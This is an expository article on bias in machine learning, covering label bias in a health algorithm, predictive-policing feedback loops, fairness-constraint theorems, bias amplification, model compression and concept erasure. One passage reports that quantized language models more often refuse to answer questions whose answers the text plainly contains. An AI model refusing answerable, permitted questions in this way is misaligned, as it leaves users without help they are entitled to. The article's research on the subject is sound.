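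The cause was the label, which was total medical spending. The software predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so a test against that label alone would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But when patients had the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient for their care to cost the same. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to distrust of the health system, the way doctors treat Black patients, and obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare.

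To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction by replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap relied on patients' actual conditions in the year that the software had to predict, so the 46.5% is a benchmark, not a result achieved by a repaired model. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. The top 3% of patients was 14.1% Black under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% Black under one that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters because the programme exists partly to save money. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first.

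Doctors had little effect on the share of enrolled patients who were Black. It was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from among those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases "are fixable". This measure supports that conclusion, but it counts only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the new label would also understate their needs, and the remaining gap would be larger than 7,758.

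The cost records were accurate, and became misleading only when developers treated them as a measure of illness. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed bias in patient management, and how much progress the health care industry had made since the study, in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast from the health policy organisation KFF.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The hospital had a cost for every patient, but a bank can learn who repays only from the applicants it approves. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, point out the same gap in bail records, because only defendants whom a judge releases can fail to appear in court. The engineering company also cannot know how well its rejected applicants would have done the job.

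These gaps do little harm if everything that influenced the decision is in the data, just as having too many old people in hospital records does little harm to a model that uses age. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded features, whether we see an outcome is unrelated to what it is.

Suppose instead that 100 people apply for a loan with identical files, and a loan officer interviews them and lends to the 50 who make the best impression. Of these, 45 repay. If 30 of the other 50 would also have repaid, the true repayment rate for such applicants is 75%, but the bank's records show 90%. If the officer judges one group accurately and another almost at random, the error will also differ between groups. The bank can't tell from its own records how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

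### How patrols create records

Decisions based on incomplete records also determine which records are collected next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, and each ball stands for a past crime record, with a different colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The officer never makes a false record, but any crime in the other area goes unrecorded that day.

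Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour. On the first day, the chance of adding an A ball is 0.5 × 0.10 = 5%, and the chance of adding a B ball is 5.5%. The expected share of B balls among the new ones is therefore 52.4%, which is exactly B's share of the crime. But these balls make later visits to B more likely. Once 60% of the balls are B balls, the daily chances are 4% and 6.6%, so B's expected share of the new ones is 62.3%. At 90%, it is 90.8%. B's expected share of the new records is always above its share of the old ones, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer will patrol only B.

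When crime rates are close, the urn can take a very long time to approach its long-run split. If we ignore chance and start with 100 records from each area, B's share reaches 60% only after about 14,000 records. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, it would pass 90% after about 9,000. A system that discards old records, as many do, reacts faster. If the two rates are equal, the urn settles on a split that depends on its starting contents and on chance, so the split doesn't show that the areas have the same crime rate.

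Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data on drug crime in Oakland. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Based on public health data, the estimated number of daily drug-use incidents was 3.69 in the first area and 2.36 in the second, which would justify sending 61% of patrols to the first, but the simulated system sent all of them there. When the researchers added crimes reported by residents, the split improved but was still wrong.

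Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction: discard records from each area in proportion to how often police go there. If areas A and B have equal crime rates but A gets 90% of patrols, A will produce nine times as many records as B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves equal numbers. In simulations, the corrected system settled around the true rates. The correction works because officers in the model discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it would not remove the bias created if officers searched more people per visit in A.

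Hiring software can create a similar loop. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes tools whose biased choices become training data for their next version.

### Two worlds with the same records

In the health study and the Oakland simulations, researchers could find the bias only because they had a second source of information. Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 trainees from group A and 1,000 from group B, with 40% of A and 20% of B labeled "success." Those may be the true rates, or 40% of each group may have succeeded and supervisors failed to record half of B's successes. The file would be identical in either case, so the employer cannot tell which is true from any calculation on the file alone.

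The recorded success rate equals the true rate multiplied by (1 − ν), where ν is the share of successes recorded as failures. B's recorded rate of 20% could mean a true rate of 20% with no errors, 25% with ν = 0.2, 40% with ν = 0.5, or 80% with ν = 0.75, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. The features can sometimes narrow the range. If 70% of B's trainees with a good reference have a recorded success, and errors are equally likely for all successful trainees in B, then ν can't be above 0.3, because no true rate can exceed 100%. But we can't confirm from the file that the errors were spread so evenly.

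A model that gives B's trainees a 20% chance of success is accurate in the first world, but in the second their real chance is twice that. If the employer tests the model on more records from the same supervisors, it will get the same good score in both worlds.

Some researchers are still trying to detect label bias automatically. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) investigates whether estimating how much each training example affects a model can reveal groups with wrong labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests an audit on images in which annotators have outlined objects such as skin lesions. The audit looks for labels that don't fit the patterns in the images. When the bias was moderate, it could identify which group had more errors and in which direction. It worked less well when the bias was severe, and the paper treats the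 audit's scores as signs of possible bias, not estimates of the error rate. We would expect this from the two worlds. If annotators outline only some of a group's lesions too small, the audit can compare those outlines with the correct ones, but if they do it every time, it has no correct outlines for comparison.

### A theorem that recovers the right answer

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain assumptions, a learning program can find the best rule for the true labels when it is trained only on corrupted ones and isn't given the error rate. The program must satisfy a fairness constraint called equal opportunity, which requires it to accept the same share of each group's successful members. This result seems to contradict the discussion above.

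Suppose the employer has 900 applicants from each group, and 300 in each group look strong on paper. In both groups, 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the others would succeed, or 40% overall. The best rule is to accept the strong applicants and reject the rest. Now suppose that half of B's successes, chosen at random, are recorded as failures. Only 40% of B's strong applicants then have a recorded success, so a program that maximises accuracy on the records will reject everyone in B.

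| Rule | Errors judged by the records | Errors judged by the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants in A, nobody in B | 360 | 540 |
| Accept strong applicants in both groups | 420 | 360 |
| Accept nobody | 540 | 720 |

The first rule looks best on the records, but the constraint forbids it because it accepts two-thirds of A's recorded successes and none of B's. The second rule accepts two-thirds of the successes in each group, and still does after the corruption, because random errors remove the same proportion of successes from B's strong applicants as from B's other applicants. A program could reject everyone in B only by rejecting everyone in A as well, which would produce too many errors on A's accurate records.

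Blum and Stangl show that this reasoning holds for every possible rule provided that

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

where r is B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best rule and ν is again the share of B's successes recorded as failures. In the example η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, so the left side is 0.6 − 0.8r, and the method works as long as B makes up less than three-quarters of the population. A longer version of the theorem allows some of B's records to be missing as well.

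The theorem assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is equally accurate for both, which together imply that the groups have the same true success rate. This means it assumes the second world. If B's success rate really were 20%, the file would be the same and the program would choose the same rule, which would make 420 errors when another rule would make only 360. Blum and Stangl accept that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they cite alleged crimes that occur at similar rates in different groups and lead to very different arrest rates. Their method is a good way to use such evidence where it exists.

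Where the errors fall also matters. Suppose that supervisors overlooked 75% of the successes among B's strong applicants and none among the others. B's recorded success rate would still be 20%, but the best rule would now accept only a third of B's recorded successes, against two-thirds of A's, so the constraint would rule it out. The choice of constraint also depends on the kind of corruption. A stricter constraint, called equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates. In the original example, the best rule appears to accept 25% of B's failures and 11% of A's, because many of B's "failures" are unrecorded successes, so equalised odds would exclude that rule. Reweighting B's recorded successes would work here, but it can fail if B's records are also incomplete.

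*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in their setting. It also extends the result to any population and any family of models, provided that the most accurate model for the true data is fair and robust. Checking this requires knowing the true labels or assuming something about how they were corrupted.

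The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated a related result, in which some of B's successes are missing from the data and the program must satisfy equalised odds. Their model had only seven adjustable numbers. It agreed with the best rule on 83.7% of new cases with 300 training examples, 94.2% with 3,000, and 98.2% with 30,000. At 3,000 examples, a model with no fairness constraint did better whenever 20% or fewer of B's successes were missing. When the groups' true success rates differed, or one group's labels were noisier, the constrained model could not recover the best rule.

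### Unfairness that survives correction

Blum and Stangl assume that records go missing at random among people with the same outcome. In practice, lenders and police officers choose people by their characteristics, and Kallus and Zhou prove that a fairness correction applied to data selected this way can leave the same group at a disadvantage.

Suppose two groups each have ten creditworthy applicants, one at each credit score from 1 to 10. In the past, a bank lent to all ten in group A but only to the five in group B with scores of 6 or more. It now wants a model that accepts 80% of the creditworthy people in each group, and it sets the cutoffs using only data on its past borrowers. In A, a cutoff of 3 accepts eight of the ten borrowers. In B, a cutoff of 7 accepts four of the five, which is also 80%. The model is fair by this measure on the bank's data, but it actually accepts only 40% of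 B's creditworthy applicants, compared with 80% of A's.

Kallus and Zhou call the cause a "disparate benefit of the doubt". The bank lent to A's weaker applicants but not to B's, so B's past borrowers make B's creditworthy people look stronger on paper than they are, and the cutoff ends up too high. Their proof implies that the same unfairness can also arise if the bank was strict with everyone but stricter with B.

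Kallus and Zhou tested the idea on New York City's records of police stops, in which officers searched people they suspected of carrying weapons. They trained a model to decide whom to stop and adjusted it so that it would target 11% of innocent people in each ethnic group in the records. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the estimated share of innocent people targeted stayed at 11% for White people but was 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for White Hispanic people.

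The exact size of the gaps in the New York figures depends on a doubtful assumption. Kallus and Zhou had no data on people whom the police did not stop, so they assumed that within each precinct and ethnic group, the people stopped resemble everyone else in their other recorded characteristics. These include the officers' reasons for suspicion, which presumably apply less often to people who were not stopped. The proof does not depend on the New York figures.

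### Evidence that can break the tie

An employer that does not know which of the two worlds it is in could re-examine a few of its records. In the second world, 200 of B's 800 recorded failures were really successes. If the employer picks 20 of the 800 at random and assesses those trainees properly, the chance of finding no hidden success is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Finding none would be strong evidence against the second world, though not against a much smaller rate of error. The employer should check A's failures too, since supervisors may have overlooked successes there. The reassessment must be independent of the original supervisors, or it may repeat their mistakes.

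Careful assessments are expensive, so auditors want to get as much as possible from each one. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) uses a small set of records with known outcomes to estimate the missing outcomes in a large set, then combines the two. In audits of health records and medical images, this cut the variance of the fairness estimates by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of known outcomes would. The method makes an audit more precise, but it cannot correct bias in the known outcomes.

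Missing outcomes need a different kind of check, because there is nothing to re-examine. A bank could lend to a random 1% of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some defaults to learn how such people behave. A police force could send some patrols to randomly chosen areas. In Ensign and colleagues' model, an officer who always chose areas at random would learn the true crime rates. Courts can hardly release or jail people at random, but some judges are more lenient than others, and Kallus and Zhou describe work by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) that uses these differences to compare defendants.

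Experiments can test whether the people who produce the labels are biased. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, suggest showing health professionals two patient profiles that are identical except for the name, which is associated with a different ethnic group in each. Different recommendations would be evidence of bias. But such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because identical recommendations would rule out only the name as a cause, and few other aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary.

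Finally, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* advises developers to find and compare several possible labels for the outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. If the labels give different results for a group, at least one of them is a poor measure for that group. Even if the results match, the labels may share a bias. For example, bills and diagnoses would both miss any illness in a patient who never sees a doctor.

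## What the design of a model adds

Even if the engineering company reassessed every past applicant, corrected every label and traced everyone missing from its files, someone would still have to decide what the program should predict, which errors matter most, how large the model may be and when to stop training. Researchers disagree about whether these decisions add bias or only pass on bias already in the data.

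### The LeCun–Gebru dispute

In June 2020, a Twitter user gave a blurred photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University program that turns blurred pictures into sharp portraits, and it produced a portrait of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said that PULSE depended on a network trained mainly on white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) covers the next week of the quarrel.

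In further tweets, which the magazine The Gradient collected, LeCun said that he had meant only this system. He listed features, architecture, objective and deployment as other causes of bias, but maintained that data had become the main one. Engineers used to design features by hand and could build their own assumptions into them, whereas modern networks learn features from raw pixels. He also argued that choosing one standard type of network over another does not favour any kind of person. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) provide some support for this in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*. They trained the same face generator on collections that were 20%, 50% and 80% Black and otherwise white, and each time the generated faces had the same mix as the collection, within the margin of error.

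Gebru's objection was partly about society. In a conference tutorial that month, she said many people now understood the need for diverse datasets, but their understanding had stopped there. VentureBeat quotes her conclusion that fairness is "not just about data sets, and it's not just about math." A face recognition program that was equally accurate for everyone could still be used mainly to watch a minority, and adding photographs to its training data would not change that. Other researchers made a more technical objection. When LeCun recommended showing a network each category equally often, Alex Rubinsteyn answered that this was an algorithmic choice too.

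An experiment on PULSE supports both sides. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then had PULSE use it to sharpen blurred pictures of 500 dogs and 125 cats. At a resolution of 8 × 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 of the cats into dogs but only 10 of the dogs into cats. With a generator trained on 80% cats, the errors went the other way, as LeCun would have predicted. But the researchers also used the mostly-dog generator with a method that picks at random among the images that could have produced the blur, giving likelier images a higher chance. With the same training data, this method got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. Cats still had a much higher error rate, 56% against 12% for dogs, so the method reduced the imbalance without removing it.

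### Where a bias is and who is responsible

*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical analysis named after a slogan from British student protests, argues that such disputes confuse where in a system a bias occurs with who is responsible for it. Answering one question does not settle the other, since a skewed dataset does not prove that its collectors were careless, and well-meaning programmers can build a biased model. Stinson argues that bias can occur at any of five stages: choosing the problem, collecting data, designing the algorithm, building the model and using it. In some cases nobody in particular is at fault. In others, people may be responsible through recklessness, if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, or through negligence, if they overlook a risk that they should have noticed.

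In Stinson's simplest example, which involves no machine learning, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, and the only way to "fix" it would have been to change people's names. The bias came from using alphabetical order for this task, since the same rule is harmless for queues at a conference desk. Stinson leaves open whether the boards should have foreseen the result.

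### How design choices distribute errors

The choice of what to predict can matter more than anything else in the design. In the health study, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. Stinson gives the example of YouTube, which trained its recommendation system to maximise watch time and clicks when it could have chosen user satisfaction or the reliability of sources.

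Developers also choose how to add up errors. Most minimise the average, which gives a large group more influence than a small one. Suppose a council with an accurate map has to place two clinics along a road. The map shows 450 people at kilometre 0, 450 at kilometre 10 and 100 at kilometre 20. Total travel is lowest with clinics at kilometres 0 and 10. Then 900 people travel no distance and the other 100 travel 10 kilometres each. If the council instead minimised the longest journey, it could put the clinics at kilometres 0 and 15. Nobody would travel more than 5 kilometres, but total travel would rise from 1,000 to 2,750 kilometres. Stinson describes the same problem in k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters, which can place every cluster centre inside a large group and treat a small, distant group as outliers.

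Using a single model for everyone can cause what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. Suppose a high reading on a blood test is a sign of illness in group A, but a low reading is the sign in group B. If the reading is the model's only input and A makes up 90% of patients, the most accurate rule is to treat high readings as illness, which is right for everyone in A and wrong for everyone in B. Balancing the data would not help, because with equal numbers from each group, every rule based on the reading alone would be wrong half the time. The model needs another input, either the patient's group or another fact that explains the difference.

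The decision threshold, the score above which a model's user acts, affects the outcome even when the model stays the same. Suppose the engineering company's program scores applicants, and men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's average slightly lower. At a cutoff where the company accepts 50% of men, it might accept 40% of women, a ratio of 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths guideline. If the company has fewer jobs and raises the cutoff until it accepts 5% of men, it will accept 2.9% of women, and the ratio will fall to 0.58.

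### How 67% becomes 100%

A model can also strengthen a bias in its data, which researchers call bias amplification. Suppose that 67% of the cooking pictures in a collection show women, that all the pictures are labelled correctly, and that a program has to guess a cook's sex from a picture that gives no other clue. If it guesses "woman" at random 67% of the time, it will be wrong in 0.67 × 0.33 + 0.33 × 0.67, or about 44%, of cases. If it always guesses "woman", it will be wrong in only 33%. A program that minimises errors will therefore guess "woman" every time, which raises the share of women from 67% in the data to 100% in the predictions and misclassifies every male cook.

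Since women outnumber men by about two to one, a clue in the picture should lead the program to answer "man" only if it is at least twice as common among male cooks as among female ones. Jalal and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain PULSE's errors. Their random method, like guessing "woman" 67% of the time, preserves the proportions but is somewhat less accurate. In the test with 8 × 8 pixels, it made 129 errors in total, compared with PULSE's 111.

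In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) investigated when neural networks amplify bias in their training data. They randomly divided pictures of everyday objects into two classes and turned some of the pictures into negatives, regardless of the object shown. They controlled the share of negatives in each class, setting it, for example, to 20% in one and 80% in the other. They then checked whether the link between negatives and class was stronger in a network's answers than in the data.

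When the data contained no such link, the networks did not create one. When the link was partial, they consistently strengthened it. The size of the effect depended on several design choices:

| What varied | What happened to amplification |
|---|---|
| Bias in the data | Generally rose with the bias, then fell as the bias neared its maximum |
| Capacity of the network | Lowest at a middle level, higher in very small and very large networks |
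| Amount of training data | Highest at a middle level, lower with very little or a great deal of data |
| Training time | Strongest early on, then declined, with a slight rise near the end |

Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on whatever is easiest to detect, and a negative is easier to recognise than an object. This would also explain the effect of training time. Early in training, the networks were accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern and inaccurate on those that did not. A developer who stopped then to save computing time would get a more biased model from the same data. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that the networks had to recognise negatives and the object was the misleading clue, early training weakened the bias instead.

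The setting that best limited amplification was not the most accurate one, so developers may have to trade some of one for the other. The experiments used two classes and artificial groups, but real characteristics such as sex are harder to separate from everything else in a picture. A model with zero amplification can still be unfair, because it may exactly reproduce an unjust pattern in its training data.

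### What compression changes

Developers often shrink a trained model so it can run on a phone or cost less to use. They can prune it, by deleting its least important connections, or quantize it, by storing its numbers less precisely. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned networks that classified celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Removing 95% of the connections reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the rate at which the networks wrongly classified men as blond rose by about half, while the rate for women rose by 6%. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training pictures, and Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression preserves overall performance by worsening performance on rare cases.

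Their figures are less one-sided than this suggests. Compression raised the false positive rate for men only from 0.9% to 1.4%, still well below the women's rate of 4.4%. The share of blond people whom the networks missed rose more for women, from 19% to 27%, than for men, from 63% to 68%. Compression clearly changed how errors were divided between men and women, but which group lost more depends on the type of error.

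Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer an explanation for why small groups are vulnerable. Ideally, training ends when no small adjustment to the model would reduce its total error. At that point, any small adjustment that helps one of two groups must harm the other by the same total amount. If group A has 900 people and group B has 100, the effect per person is nine times as large in B. Pruning is a large adjustment made without regard to either group, so people in B could lose more. People the model classified with low confidence are also at risk, since a slight change can reverse its answer. The paper's theorem gives only an upper limit on each group's loss, but the experimental results are consistent with it. In a test on faces, accuracy for white people, who made up 42% of the data, held steady or rose with heavy pruning, while accuracy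 for the smallest group, at 7%, fell sharply.

Tran and colleagues also retrained pruned networks with a penalty for unequal errors. In networks with 90% of their connections removed, the penalty cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups from 13.4 to 5 percentage points but lowered overall accuracy from 56% to 47%.

Those experiments used older image classifiers. Recent work on language models also finds large changes, but in no consistent direction. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions. Even where the overall bias score showed no significant change, 13% to 14% of answers on two multiple-choice tests switched between biased and unbiased, as did 21% in a test of conversation. Answers the original model was unsure about were the most likely to switch, as Tran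 and colleagues' account would suggest. The changes also differed between groups. Across the quantized versions of one model, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%. Larger models were not reliably more stable, but milder compression caused far fewer significant changes. Storing numbers in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for methods using 4 bits.

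The result can also depend on how researchers measure bias. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger quantization consistently made models' written answers less even-handed in one test, but had an effect of under 2% when the researchers looked at the probabilities the models gave each answer.

A lower bias score after compression may only mean that a model answers fewer questions. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 families on questions about people from different social groups. Of 50 versions compressed by quantization, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the originals, but 20 of those 26 also said more often that the answer could not be determined when the text plainly contained it. In one case, biased answers fell by 15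 percentage points and these needless refusals rose by 16. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions, and only 14 of the 50 versions shifted in the same direction under all five wordings. These are small models, and much larger commercial ones may behave differently. Still, a developer who tests a model for bias and then compresses it needs to test it again for each social group.

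### Would clean data be enough?

Many of these patterns begin in the data, as a defender of LeCun's first tweet could argue. Hall and colleagues' networks amplified nothing when there was no bias to amplify, and PULSE favoured whichever animal was in the majority. But the data cannot explain why the errors fall differently when the data stay the same. Maluleke and colleagues took a generator trained on a popular collection of faces, the one behind PULSE, and changed a single setting that makes pictures look more realistic but less varied. In their samples, the share of Black faces, which was only 4% to begin with because of the data, fell to zero.

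Accurate data would not prevent amplification either. If two-thirds of cooks really are women, a program trained on perfectly accurate data to minimise errors will still label every cook whose sex is unclear as a woman. To prevent this, the data would have to show no relationship between sex and cooking, which would misrepresent who cooks.

Balancing the groups in the training data often makes sense, but an equal mix may not be the best one for a given model. Maluleke and colleagues cite face recognition experiments by Gwilliam and colleagues in which training sets with a majority of African faces tended to reduce racial bias more than balanced sets did. Equal numbers of pictures evidently did not make the program equally good at telling people apart in each group. A developer could find the right proportions only by training the model and measuring its errors for each group, and might have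 to do this again after changing the model's design.

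## What it would take to remove bias completely

Suppose the engineering company asks its engineers to remove all information about sex from the data so that its model does not favour men over women. They could delete the column for sex, change how much each file counts, or edit the numbers that the model computes from each CV. Each method satisfies a different condition. The easiest condition to meet is that the files do not state an applicant's sex. The hardest is that no program, however powerful, could work out the applicant's sex from what the model receives.

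### Deleting the attribute

If the company deletes the column for sex, two applicants whose files differ only in that column will always get the same decision. But few real applicants differ only in that column, because sex is associated with much else in a file. Deleting obvious proxies for sex, such as the name of a women's college, has a limited effect because weak clues add up. Suppose a file contains yes-or-no features, each true of 60% of men and 40% of women and otherwise unrelated. A program that guesses sex from one of them will be right 60% of the time. If it uses 25 and goes with the majority, it will be right about 85% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. None of these features would stand out as a proxy, and some may be relevant to the job.

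*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) points to mortgage software that tends to approve fewer minority applicants even when it is supposedly blind to race. Images may have no race label to remove, yet *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which programs recognised a patient's race from X-rays.

A company could instead delete the records that taught its model to discriminate. In *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, Verma, Ernst and Just (2021) generate pairs of imaginary people who are alike except for a protected attribute and find the pairs that a model treats differently. They rank the training records by their estimated contribution to those decisions, delete the top-ranked records, and retrain the model. In their example, a bank has seven past loan decisions, and a model trained on them treats 26%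 of 700 pairs differently. Deleting one record, the refusal of a Black applicant with a high income, leaves only one such pair. Deleting the second-ranked record as well raises the share to 16%, so the method stops after the first.

On real datasets, the share of pairs the model treated differently often fell to 0%, so by this measure Verma and colleagues removed the bias. But when the pairs differ only in race, as in the bank example, any model that doesn't use race as an input would also score 0%, even if it relied heavily on postcodes. The method also requires data on each person's race to find the records, so a bank that has already deleted that column cannot use it.

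### Making some records count more

Reweighting leaves every record and label in place but changes how much each record counts in training. Amsterdam used it on a model for detecting welfare fraud. The standard formula, from Kamiran and Calders, is

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have a given combination of group and label if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it.

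Suppose the company's files cover 100 men and 100 women, and managers hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Half the applicants are men and managers hired 45% of all applicants, so if sex and hiring were unrelated, hired men would make up 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the files. They actually make up 30%, so each hired man gets a weight of 0.225/0.30 = 0.75.

| | Files | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
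| Men hired | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Men rejected | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Women hired | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Women rejected | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

In the weighted files, managers hired 45% of each sex. A model trained on them may still treat men and women differently, because the weights don't apply to next year's applicants. Suppose managers hired everyone with a certain certificate and nobody without it. The weighted files contain no exception to this rule, so the model will learn it and accept 60% of men and 30% of women, as before. Reweighting can change the model's decisions only where applicants with similar files had different outcomes.

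Reweighting also removes any difference between the groups' rates, which causes harm if the difference is real. Ionescu and colleagues simulated medical datasets with correct labels and a real difference in how often each group had a condition. The damage was greatest when 13.5% of the minority had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority, and the minority made up a fifth of the data. Reweighting raised the minority's miss rate, the share of its cases that the model failed to detect, by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the groups' miss rates shrank, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

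The formula shows why most of the harm fell on the minority. Dividing both parts of the fraction by P(group) leaves P(label)/P(label | group), so a case's weight is the overall rate of the condition divided by the rate in that person's group. In this simulation the overall rate is 10.7%, close to the majority's. A minority case therefore gets a weight of 0.107/0.135, or about 0.79, while a majority case gets 1.07. If the groups were equally large, the weights would be 0.87 and 1.18.

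Ionescu and colleagues point out that the effect would be different if clinics had overlooked some of the minority's cases. The minority would then seem healthier than it was, and reweighting might partly correct the error. They give postpartum depression as an example, since American women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for it. A developer has to know which situation applies before reweighting, and cannot tell from the labels.

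### Hiding an attribute from linear programs

Modern models convert each word, CV or image into a list of numbers, often several hundred long, called an embedding, and make their predictions from it. Concept erasure edits the embeddings so that other programs can no longer recover an attribute such as sex from them.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) solved this problem exactly in *LEACE* for linear programs, which multiply each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and add up the results. They proved that a linear program can do no better than giving everyone the same answer if, and only if, the average embedding is the same in every group. This holds for every convex measure of error, including those usually used in training. By such a measure, a linear program cannot do better on a group than it would if everyone in the group had the group's average embedding. If all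 the groups have the same average, the program would then give everyone the same answer.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. For an attribute with two values, its formula can be written as

new x = x − s(x) × (m₁ − m₀)

Here x is a person's embedding, and m₁ and m₀ are the average embeddings of the two groups. The score s(x) is the best linear predictor of the attribute, shifted so that its overall average is zero and scaled so that its average is 1 higher in the first group than in the second. The subtraction therefore removes exactly the difference between the two averages and eliminates only one dimension of the embedding.

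Programs that combine numbers in other ways can still find the attribute. Suppose each embedding contains two numbers. Half the men have (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), while half the women have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. Neural networks can easily learn combinations like this.

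Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured how much gender information remains after LEACE. They trained a small neural network to tell words associated with men from words associated with women, using a collection of word embeddings called GloVe. The network was right 100% of the time before erasure and 96.3% afterwards, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. On embeddings of people's biographies, a network identified the person's gender 99.4% of the time before LEACE and 98.6% afterwards.

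Belrose and colleagues suggested that linear erasure might be enough even for neural networks, because research indicates that networks store many features along straight directions. Saillenfest and Lemberger's results show that it is not enough when someone trains a new network on the erased embeddings. If the engineering company used only a linear scoring rule, LEACE would give men and women the same average score on the data used to fit LEACE. A cutoff could still accept more men than women if the men's scores were more spread out.

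LEACE can also remove information that a model needs for its task, because the direction that separates men from women may also help to separate engineers from nurses. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) developed a version called SPLICE that removes the same direction but leaves the embeddings' covariance with the task label unchanged. They also proved that a linear classifier retrained on the erased embeddings without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE, because the two methods only arrange the remaining information differently and retraining compensates for that. SPLICE can help when retraining includes such a penalty, or when a model is too expensive to retrain.

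### Hiding it from every program

An attribute is hidden from every possible program only if the erased embeddings are statistically independent of it. This condition is written I(Z;A) = 0, where A is the attribute, Z is the erased embedding, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. Replacing every embedding with the same value would meet the condition, but it would also erase all other information, and the difficulty is keeping as much of that as possible.

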